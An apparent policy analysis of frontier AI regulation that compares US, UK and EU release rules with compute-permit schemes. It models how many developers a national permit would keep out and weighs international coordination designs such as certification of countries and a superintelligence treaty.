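The bill wasn't yet law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

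### The American drafts

In Washington, the main disagreement is over how hard it should be for the government to block a model. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. Stan relays a Reuters report, based on two Senate aides and two other people, that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

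The negotiators hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Thune and Cruz lose their majority in January, so any final bill may be quite different.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would allow a model's release or use to be blocked only if the harm were foreseeable and imminent. The harm would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

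Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Under the Senate draft, the government would decide first and the developer would have to go to court. That difference could matter a lot, because a new model's risks are uncertain before release and whichever side has the burden of proof is likely to lose. Anthropic's version would presumably also have prevented a repeat of the June order that made the company withdraw two models within hours.

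People who work on AI safety strongly criticized the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because outside evaluators would only have to register and could certify themselves. The developer could also pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price.

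Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". But the criticism of the evaluators and the narrow trigger is about the bill's design, so more precise wording on state laws wouldn't address it.

As reported, neither draft's rules depend on where the developer trained the model, so an American developer couldn't avoid them by moving a training run to Norway.

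### What release rules miss

A review at release happens after the weights exist, which is too late if the model is dangerous even without being sold.

The AI Act partly deals with this by starting some duties early. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 count the main training run as part of a model's life, so a provider has to consider risks during training. But these duties depend on the developer bringing the model to Europe, and a developer can train the model before deciding whether to do that.

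Theft is a related problem, because a thief could use the model without submitting it for review. A release rule can make good security a condition of selling the model, as the AI Act does, but someone could steal the weights months before the sale. The British bill might help a little. Business Quarter reports that it would extend reporting to serious security incidents that don't disrupt a service, so a British data center might have to report a break-in that exposed weights. The data center would have to send a first notice within 24 hours, but copying the weights takes less than an hour.

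A developer can also use a model without releasing it. It might keep its most capable model for its own research or software development and sell a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers. The government would then review only the smaller, less dangerous model. Under its preamble, the AI Act generally doesn't cover models that a company uses purely for internal work, unless that work is essential to a product it sells or affects people's rights. Anthropic's draft covers a model's "use" as well as its release, so it might apply to internal use, but the government would first have to learn about the model and then convince a court.

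A release rule also doesn't reach a model that its developer sells only in other countries, though the people harmed may live anywhere. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. The European Commission's guidelines close one route into the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes Europe and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties. This protects European customers from an unreviewed product but doesn't prevent attacks from outside Europe.

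Release rules are hardest to enforce on open-weight models. The AI Act covers these models and drops most of its exemptions for them when they pose systemic risk. But a Chinese laboratory with no European office, assets or paying customers has little reason to fear a fine. Anyone can download its model, and withdrawing it later doesn't remove the copies. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that restraint by careful developers helps only until open models catch up, because users can then run similar models without safeguards. It also notes that the main sites for sharing models, GitHub and Hugging Face, depend on American infrastructure. The United States could therefore do more than Europe to get a model taken down, though a developer could still host the weights elsewhere.

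### How often regulation has delayed models

The most common objection to release rules is that people in the country get new models late or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tested this on 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared each release with the American one and used public sources to work out the most likely reason for any difference.

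The researchers found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, or 67 in total. The researchers examined the causes of 68 cases, so they apparently counted a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or missing language support.

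Few of the delays involved the best models. The model that ranked highest at the time was never late in the UK and was late only once in the EU, where the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived after 71 days, though European programmers could use the model from the first day. Meta was the slowest company, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late in the UK or the EU.

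The percentages are hard to turn into a cost because they count a short delay the same as a permanent absence. The causes are also less certain than the delays, because a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe has some reason to blame the regulators, and public sources will tend to repeat its explanation.

The larger problem is that these delays came mostly from data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The study is therefore good evidence that regulation can delay models, but weak evidence about what a safety review would do. A government that could block releases might cause longer delays, since a safety review would be useless if it never held a model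 back.

John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of such delays. Euronews adds that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules for AI, and that applying them rigidly could cause further delays.

The same figures can also support release rules. The EU has some of the world's strictest data laws, yet it got 89 percent of releases at the same time as the United States. The four companies usually found it worthwhile to comply.

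### Whether one country has enough leverage

Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, argued on 6 December that Britain shouldn't legally require independent testing of AI models before release. He said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had been more open to the idea, saying the government would consider required testing if the existing arrangements failed (UC Today, *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*).

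Reynolds's claim is wrong if taken literally, because Parliament can pass whatever law it likes. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It is harder to say whether developers would accept those terms or leave.

That depends on how much they sell in the country and what the law requires of them. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, spread across the world in proportion to GDP. The table lists its revenue in each market, along with other sources of leverage.

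| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, roughly | $30 trillion | $20 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Developer's revenue there | $13 billion | $8.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Share of world AI computing | About 75% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Major developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Mistral | Google DeepMind, under American ownership |
| Power over releases, early December 2026 | Nominally voluntary reviews, export orders | Can restrict or withdraw models | None specific to AI models |

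If Britain required a two-month review, the developer would lose at most about $280 million in British sales. It would probably wait, since leaving would lose it $1.7 billion in sales every year. But if Britain demanded a change to the model that cost $3 billion a year worldwide, the developer would do better to leave. It would make the same change if Europe or the United States demanded it, to keep its customers there. The sales figures are revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller, so the developer would leave over a less expensive change than they suggest. A small country can therefore get developers to accept a test, but it has less power over how they build the model.

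Reynolds's worry is more convincing when applied to delay. A two-month review would do the developer little harm, but British companies would spend those two months without a model that their competitors, and perhaps attackers, already had. GovAI's finding that Britain never had to wait for the top model doesn't rule out such a delay, because Britain has never had a legal testing requirement.

Britain could also lose early access to leading models, which the EU mostly doesn't have. Its AI Security Institute tests these models before release under voluntary agreements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. British officials fear that the institute could lose this access if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The fear seems reasonable,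 but it also implies that the companies can end Britain's main form of oversight whenever they like.

The EU is in a stronger position because few developers would give up a market of 450 million people. But it controls little else. It has a small share of the world's AI chips, and nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. If the Commission made an American developer withdraw a model, Europeans would lose access to it, but the developer could keep using it and selling it everywhere else.

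The United States has the largest market and most of the developers. It can punish American companies at home and keep foreign companies' models away from American customers. An American release rule would therefore affect almost every developer that wants to make money from a leading model. The exceptions would be developers that can rely on customers elsewhere or don't need customers.

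## Whether one country's permit can screen who enters

A compute permit is meant to screen developers, keeping unsafe or unready ones from doing threshold-scale runs. An unsafe developer might ignore worrying test results. An unready one might mean well but have security so weak that thieves could copy its weights. A country can refuse only the developers it has power over, so the permit's effect depends on how many of the world's developers that includes and on what they do after a refusal.

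### What the screening is for

A government doesn't need a permit to protect its people from bad products, because a release rule covers every model sold in the country. Protecting them from attacks is harder, since an attacker can use a model from any country. A permit helps against attacks only to the extent that the danger comes from domestic developers.

Another aim is to have fewer frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, worldwide. Each additional developer adds another chance of a careless decision or a theft. Stopping a developer in Texas serves this aim as much as stopping one in Beijing, so the permit's effect depends on the share of the world's developers that the country can stop.

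A government may instead want to slow the race between developers to allow more time for safety work. Its permit then has to cover both the leaders and their closest rivals. Stopping the company in tenth place wouldn't slow the others, and slowing only the leading domestic developers might encourage a foreign rival that now has a chance of winning.

### How many developers a permit would stop

Suppose H developers at home and F abroad are able to do threshold-scale runs. The government refuses a share r of the home developers, and a share m of the refused ones move abroad and train anyway. Out of a world total of H + F, the permit keeps out:

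developers kept out = r(1 − m)H

With six home developers, four foreign ones and a refusal rate of one third, the government refuses two. If half of the refused developers move (m = 0.5), the permit keeps out one of the world's ten developers. If only a tenth move, it keeps out 1.8 on average. Better enforcement abroad can nearly double the effect, but it can't keep out more than the two refused developers.

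The effect also depends on which two developers the government refuses. Suppose four of the ten are unsafe, two at home and two abroad. If the government refuses both unsafe home developers and one of them moves, the number of unsafe developers falls from four to three. If it refuses two home developers at random and one of them moves, it has only a one-in-three chance of stopping an unsafe developer and will probably stop a safe one instead.

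The formula leaves out developers that improve in order to get approval, though prompting those improvements might be the most useful thing a permit could do. A government that got all six home developers to fix their security, and then refused none of them, would score zero.

### Replacement by foreign developers

A developer that stops leaves behind customers, investors and staff. If a foreign newcomer picks up enough of them to do its own threshold-scale run, the number of developers doesn't fall. If b is the average number of such newcomers for each developer that stops, then:

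net reduction = r(1 − m)(1 − b)H

With m and b both at 0.5, the permit removes only half a developer out of ten. If b is 1, the permit has no net effect, no matter how many developers the government refuses. If b is above 1, the permit adds developers, which could happen if a refused company's staff split up and founded two foreign start-ups.

A ban on selling unapproved models at home should make moving less attractive, which lowers m. But developers that moved anyway would lose their home customers, and newcomers could compete for those customers too. If b newcomers appear for each refusal, the net reduction becomes rH(1 − m − b), which is zero when m + b = 1. For example, if half of the refused developers move, one newcomer for every two refusals would cancel the reduction.

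Customers do seem willing to switch to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies made the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models, at one point in mid-July. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Another Fortune article (2026) reported that the food delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work. These customers don't depend on Chinese data centers. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread.

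But many of a refused company's customers would go to the American developers that got approval, and extra sales for an existing foreign developer don't create a new one. The sums may also be too small to fund a new entrant. Suppose a refused developer had $2 billion in annual sales, and half of its customers switched to Chinese models at a fifth of the price. Chinese companies would together gain $200 million a year, slightly less than the cost of renting compute for one training run of 10^26 FLOP at December prices. If the refused developer had $20 billion in annual sales, they would gain $2 billion a year, which could pay for several such runs.

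Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives the best reason to expect replacement. He counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a phone maker and a food delivery company, while the American frontier has mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So China has "no single point of failure", and newcomers regularly surprise even people who follow the country closely. Gul is writing about competition, not permits, but if the US refused a developer a permit, one of these Chinese companies could presumably fill the gap.

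Most of those candidates have too little computing power to do so soon. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as two of the best-known Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce chips equivalent to only 1 to 2 percent of American AI computing output in 2026. So b is probably well below 1 today for runs above 10^26 FLOP. It could rise quickly if Chinese chip production grew or the United States loosened its export controls.

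Staff could also move. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that many Chinese researchers work in the United States for the higher pay, the computing power and the colleagues. Refusing their employer a permit takes away the computing power, and some might then go home to join a company that has enough.

### How many developers there are now

We know of no verified count of the developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but put only two above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Several other models on the list had no numerical estimate. In May 2026, Sexton (2026) still wrote of "only a handful" in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, but relied on the same 2025 research.

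The number must be higher by now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most computing power, and all of them could easily do such a run. A developer needs only about 8,100 B200s to finish one in six months, so Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could do it too.

The Chinese number is less certain because good Chinese models may not need that much computation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At six FLOP per active weight per token, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly twice as many tokens as in the earlier example of a 10^27 run, so K3 may well be below the threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Meituan probably have enough chips for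 a larger run, but we don't know whether they have done one.

The example's six American and four foreign developers are therefore illustrative. At least eight American companies have enough chips. If there were eight developers at home and four abroad, with the same refusal rate and half of the refused developers still moving, the permit would keep out 1.3 of the twelve, or 11 percent instead of 10. With six at home and ten abroad, it would keep out one of sixteen, or 6 percent. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If many new companies train them, a permit with a fixed threshold would need far more reviewers, and each refusal would keep out a smaller share of developers.

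### The same permit in the United States, Britain and China

The table applies the formula to the ten developers in the example. We assume that each country refuses a third of its own developers and that all four foreign developers are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, so we count it as British in the British row and as American in the others.

| Country with the permit | Home developers | Foreign developers | Kept out if half of those refused move | Kept out if a tenth move |
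|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| China | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.2 |

Even the small British figures are too high. If Britain refused DeepMind a permit, Google could do the run in the United States, where it has far more chips, so m would be close to 1. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in both Britain and the United States to ban AI that far surpasses humans. The British bill could express a position or start a negotiation, but it wouldn't keep many developers from building such a system. The same is true of most countries, because they have no leading developer at all. Their power comes from their customers, so a release rule would be more useful to them.

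China would have less trouble with developers moving training abroad. A Chinese developer that was refused a permit would need foreign chips to do so, and the American rule of November 2026 would make those harder to rent. Setting the permit's compute threshold would be harder than preventing such moves. If Kimi K3 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a Chinese permit copied from the American proposals would not cover it, so China would need a threshold of perhaps 10^25 FLOP.

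The United States could keep out the most developers, but it also has the most to lose if foreign ones replace them.

### Whether a permit would hand the lead to China

Sexton, who works on AI policy at the think tank Third Way, warns that if oversight becomes punitive, companies will innovate elsewhere and the United States will "hand momentum to China". He also wants strict federal rules for the most advanced models. His objection applies to a permit authority that refuses too many permits or delays them too long.

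Refusing a few weak applicants wouldn't cost the country its lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The lead depends on the best American company. If the government refused two of six developers and the best one kept training, China would be no closer. (Gul doubts that there is a single lead to lose, because different Chinese companies do well at different things, as ByteDance has with video.)

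Delaying everyone is more dangerous. Suppose the leading American developer trains one new generation of models a year and waits two months for approval each time. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to five months after one generation and disappear with the fourth. Letting developers apply before their chips are ready would avoid most of the delay. Chinese developers might also slow down, because some of them train their models on the answers of American models and would have to wait for new ones.

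A pause could use up the lead much faster. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would last until a new cabinet department was ready to review models, and setting one up could easily take more than seven months. The sponsors evidently don't think an American law is enough, because their summary says they also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

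Supporters of a permit can reply that the United States can control most of what a developer needs for a large training run. The five developers with the most computing power are all American, and Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. These figures show that Chinese developers would have trouble overtaking American ones in the next year or two. They are weaker evidence that the United States could stop a developer from training abroad after denying it a permit, because that depends on whether the law covers foreign training runs and chips already abroad.

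Severe penalties would make leaving less attractive. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolving the company. Wilkins adds that employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. These penalties would do little against someone who lawfully trained a model abroad, so the bill would have to clearly cover foreign training runs.

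Some staff might also refuse to move abroad. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. A company that left to escape the law would risk losing employees who share their view, often the people it would most need for safety work.

### Whether a permit would protect large companies

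Another objection is that large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their business. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, and President Trump has resisted them. The executives may well be sincere, since companies can believe a danger is real and still prefer rules that suit them.

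The cost of applying is probably a newcomer's smallest obstacle. The $20 million assumed in the decision rule would add 6 to 9 percent to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at December rents, and less than 1 percent to the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run. A start-up that stays below the threshold would pay nothing. Even without a permit requirement, new American companies are far behind. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the best model from Thinking Machines, one of the best-known American AI start-ups, scored 26 in October on an index where the top five scored between 54 and 58.

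A newcomer's bigger disadvantage would be its lack of a record, since the regulator would have to judge applicants partly on their past conduct. The regulator is also more likely to be blamed for approving a developer that causes a disaster than for refusing a harmless start-up. Supporters can't fully answer the objection that this favors established companies, because a permit that reduces the number of frontier developers also reduces competition. They can only argue that the added safety justifies the lost competition, and make sure that established companies don't decide what counts as safe.

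AI companies have had a lot of influence on legislation so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, critics called it autocratic for letting companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

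Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks regulators need developers' technical advice but developers shouldn't write their own rules. He is skeptical of private testing firms modeled on credit rating agencies, because before the financial crisis banks paid those agencies to rate their securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. If a permit authority used such standards, a newcomer could prove itself by passing tests instead of spending years building a reputation.

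#### Who can escape more easily

Established developers could avoid a permit that applied only on American soil more easily than newcomers could. Google and Meta have or are planning sites abroad, and could train there while serving foreign users from home. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which also operate in Indonesia and Norway, so the two developers might only have to change an existing contract. A newcomer would have to find a foreign cluster and would have less to offer its owner than a customer that spends billions. A badly drafted permit could therefore bind new companies but not the largest ones, as the critics fear.

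If the permit covered American companies wherever they trained, newcomers could avoid it more easily than established developers. A dozen researchers starting a company in Norway would leave much less behind, and they would need far fewer chips for a run just above the threshold than a leading developer needs for its next model. The wider law would therefore do more to slow the race between the leaders than to keep new developers out.

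### What delay and information are worth

A refused developer that moves abroad may still lose time. Suppose again that the government refuses two of six home developers, that one gives up, and that the other needs a year to set up abroad. Over three years, the ten developers would otherwise have had 30 developer-years of threshold-scale training. The permit removes three of those years for the developer that gives up and one for the developer that moves, or 13 percent of the total. Counting only the developer that gives up, as one of ten, would put the reduction at 10 percent. If the second developer already has a foreign site, its delay is only about a month, and the reduction stays close to 10 percent.

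A refusal also delays a developer that stays and trains just below a fixed threshold. If better algorithms keep halving the computation it needs every nine months, it could match a refused run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP nine months later with a run of 10^26. Matching a refused run of 10^27 FLOP would take about two and a half years. A permit with a fixed threshold therefore delays the largest models longer than those only slightly above the threshold.

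A delay is useful only if someone uses the time, for instance to finish safety tests or fix software that a new model could attack. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

A permit requirement may be more useful for the information it gives the government than for the delay it causes, and it could help even if it never stopped a run. Since the most advanced models are American, an American permit authority would hear about new capabilities before anyone could build them elsewhere. Suppose a developer applies two months before a five-month training run and releases the model as soon as it is finished. If Chinese developers match the model seven months after its release, the government will have had 14 months' warning.

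A reporting duty like the one in Biden's executive order would give the government much the same warning as a permit, without making developers wait for approval. It would also give developers less reason to move training abroad, and the government learns nothing from a developer that trains abroad without applying for a permit. The need for information therefore justifies a permit mainly if developers would be more honest or thorough when they need approval. That is plausible, since an authority can refuse an incomplete application, but we know of no study that tests it for AI.

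### Free Chinese models

A developer refused a permit may not need to train a large model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and anyone can download, modify and run them (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). An American developer could use its own computing power to improve those weights. Cursor did something similar with an earlier Kimi model, and Thinking Machines used one to generate early training data.

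Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 48 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a permit law counted both the original training and later additions, as the FRONTIER Act does, a developer refused a permit could still add about 7 × 10^25 FLOP before reaching the threshold, more than twice what Moonshot would have used. If the law counted only the developer's own computation, the developer could add even more.

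Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how much a refusal can protect people at home. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the government refused to let a careless American company train a model that was good at hacking, criminals could probably download a similar one within a year of when the company would have finished. The refusal could still prevent an accident at that company, and defenders would have more time to prepare.

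This gap could widen, since Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and on copying American models' answers would give democracies a commanding lead in AI by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls because it sells the models that Chinese developers copy, but slower copying would also keep an American permit refusal effective for longer.

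## How much international coverage would be enough

A developer gains from moving when the other country asks less of it. If the host country requires the same permit and judges applications in the same way, the developer pays for the move and still faces the review. In the earlier example, staying cost the weak applicant $3.62 billion because it had a 60 percent chance of refusal. Going to a country with an identical permit would cost it $4.01 billion, which is the same amount plus $90 million for the move and $300 million for a month's delay. (This assumes that nobody stops a run the host has approved.)

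The two permits have to match fairly closely. If the host were about eight percentage points less likely to refuse, the applicant would do better to move.

Countries would also have to honor each other's refusals. After a refusal at home, applying in a second country would cost the developer an expected $4.01 billion, less than the $5 billion it would lose by giving up. If five countries each had a 60 percent chance of refusing the developer and decided independently, all five would refuse only 8 percent of the time. Real reviewers would look at the same record and agree more often, but a persistent developer would still have several chances.

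A group's share of the world's computing is a poor guide to whether the group is large enough. If members had 95 percent of the world's roughly 32 million H100-equivalents, outsiders would still have 1.6 million, enough for eight simultaneous six-month training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. Most of those chips would be scattered or busy, but a developer refused a permit would need only one suitable site.

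### Why permits need coordination more than most rules

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, give four reasons for governments to coordinate: harm that crosses borders, regulatory arbitrage, some governments' lack of capacity to regulate, and the need for different countries' rules to work together. They applied these reasons to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from coordination in areas including oversight of computing providers and model evaluations. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy and chip distribution.

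Permits aren't one of the nine areas, but the second reason applies to them especially strongly. A rule against biased hiring software applies where the employer hires, and the employer can't move its job applicants abroad. A rule on releasing models similarly applies where the customers are. But a permit applies to training, which a developer can do in another country. A reporting duty also applies to training, but it gives developers much less reason to leave.

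A dangerous model can harm people far from the country that hosted the training, so the host has less reason to be careful. Also, few governments have staff who can judge a plan for a large training run.

### Four ways to coordinate

The least ambitious design would have member countries put the same duties on companies that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies verify who their large customers are, record what they use and cut off those that break the rules. Under a compute permit, such a company in any member country would also check for an approval before letting a large training run start. The paper warns that if only one country imposed duties on these companies, customers could go elsewhere, and the riskiest projects would have the most reason to. It suggests an international body like the Financial Action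 Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and checks whether countries follow them.

Heim and colleagues also call for research on the elasticity of the computing market, meaning how strongly demand responds when rules or prices change. They offer no estimate, and we know of none published since. Without one, nobody can calculate from data, even roughly, how many countries a permit would need to cover.

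*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To penalize countries that stay out, members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop sending them advanced chips. The example standards include licenses for developing models above 10^24 FLOP and for data centers with more than 1,000 chips.

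Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can keep out airlines from countries that don't. For AI, the organization could also monitor companies on behalf of small countries that lack a regulator. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) similarly suggests that an international agency could harmonize and monitor national rules, including approvals before training.

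Mutual recognition requires less of outsiders. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security risks of advanced models, with "a path toward allied mutual recognition". A developer that passed a British review, for example, wouldn't have to repeat it in the United States. This would save time and give allies a reason to build similar agencies. But developers would choose the most lenient reviewer unless the allies agreed on a common standard. The allies would also need to recognize each other's refusals as well as approvals. Even then, mutual recognition wouldn't stop a developer from training in a country outside the arrangement.

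The most demanding design is a treaty to prevent superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

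These limits are far below the usual American threshold. At 35 percent utilization, 81 B200s could do 10^24 FLOP in six months, and one could do 10^22 FLOP in 147 days. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which the paper puts at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more computation. The paper acknowledges that this would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

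| Design | Who must join | What members do | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching duties for operators | Countries with large data centers | Make operators check customers and stop unapproved runs | Nothing at first, possibly chips later |
| Certification of countries | Large markets and chip exporters | License large runs and limit trade with uncertified countries | Sales to members and advanced chips |
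| Mutual recognition | The United States and its allies | Accept each other's reviews | A faster route to approval |
| Treaty | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Ban the largest runs and monitor chips | Chips, and trade if members impose sanctions |

Certification seems the best fit of the four for a permit. It lets each country keep its own regulator and lets approved developers continue, but still puts pressure on countries that host developers who were refused a permit. The standard that countries have to meet could include duties for operators.

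### Whether members would know about a run

Operators already have much of the information they would need. Their bills record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the customer's computation. Heim and colleagues add that power use and traffic between servers can help distinguish training a model from serving one. A customer could disguise a training run by computing less efficiently, but that would be expensive at this scale.

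A developer that owns its data center could report false figures, so a regulator would have to inspect the data center. Customers could also split a run between operators. Heim and colleagues consider this impractical because a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would need more than ten operators to stay below the threshold at each. That argument doesn't apply to a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which a developer could split between two operators, one after the other. To detect this, operators in member countries would have to share some customer records.

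Governments would also have to trust each other's regulators. Trager and colleagues leave the inspection of each company to its home government, because foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets. Scher and colleagues expect much less trust, so they want inspectors where the chips are, independent American and Chinese intelligence gathering, and a ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take almost six years to do 10^24 FLOP but only three weeks to do 10^22, so small hidden groups of chips could still do training runs that are supposed to need approval.

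Members of the group could probably use satellite images to find every site outside it that is large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP, though they might not know what the chips there were doing. They could easily miss a run of 10^26 FLOP altogether.

### The smallest useful groups

International coverage can start with a group of countries. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect governments and companies to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the cost of different rules in every country, which may lead clubs of countries to harmonize their rules. Three small clubs would each cover a different part of the problem.

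The first group is the countries that supply advanced chips and the tools to make them. The United States designs most of the chips, Taiwan makes them, South Korea supplies much of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan build essential factory equipment. Together, these five governments could attach a permit condition to nearly every new advanced chip sold outside China. If the United States imposed the condition alone, its allies might resent it or help their companies replace American parts. A joint condition would still miss Chinese chips and chips already abroad, as an American one would.

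A group of host countries could cover existing chips, but how many countries it needs depends heavily on the threshold. For runs of 10^27 FLOP, the group could start with the United States, Malaysia and Britain, which have the only known operating sites that are large enough, though Britain's is large enough only at 8-bit precision. Norway and the Emirates should join before their new sites fill up. For runs of 10^26 FLOP, the group would also need Indonesia, Australia and many other countries with 8,100 B200s in one place. A government that wants matching permits soon might do better with a higher threshold and fewer partners, though it would miss smaller runs.

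The group of host countries would have to keep adding members, because a developer can build in a country that hasn't joined. Construction usually takes more than a year, which gives members some time to negotiate with the new host. The group would also leave out China, but an American developer that was refused a permit is unlikely to go there.

The United States and China together have 85 to 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and nearly all the leading developers. In the earlier example with ten developers, permits in both countries would cover all ten, instead of the six covered by an American permit alone. But both governments would have to apply the requirement to their own companies wherever they trained. Otherwise, developers that were refused a permit could train in Malaysia.

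Covering only the United States and China would still miss new developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause in both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. A permit lets most developers continue, so these figures are better evidence of how far behind the rest of the world is than of what a permit would achieve.

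Which countries need to take part depends on the goal. A US law covering American developers' training runs abroad, along with cooperation from a few host countries, might be enough to keep those developers from avoiding a US permit. Preventing anyone anywhere from building a dangerous kind of model requires China's participation.

### The profit from staying out

A country that doesn't join can sell computing power to developers that members have refused a permit. In the earlier example, a refused developer loses $5 billion if it gives up, while the delay and risk of training abroad cost it $800 million. It would therefore pay up to $4.2 billion for the move itself, which normally costs $90 million.

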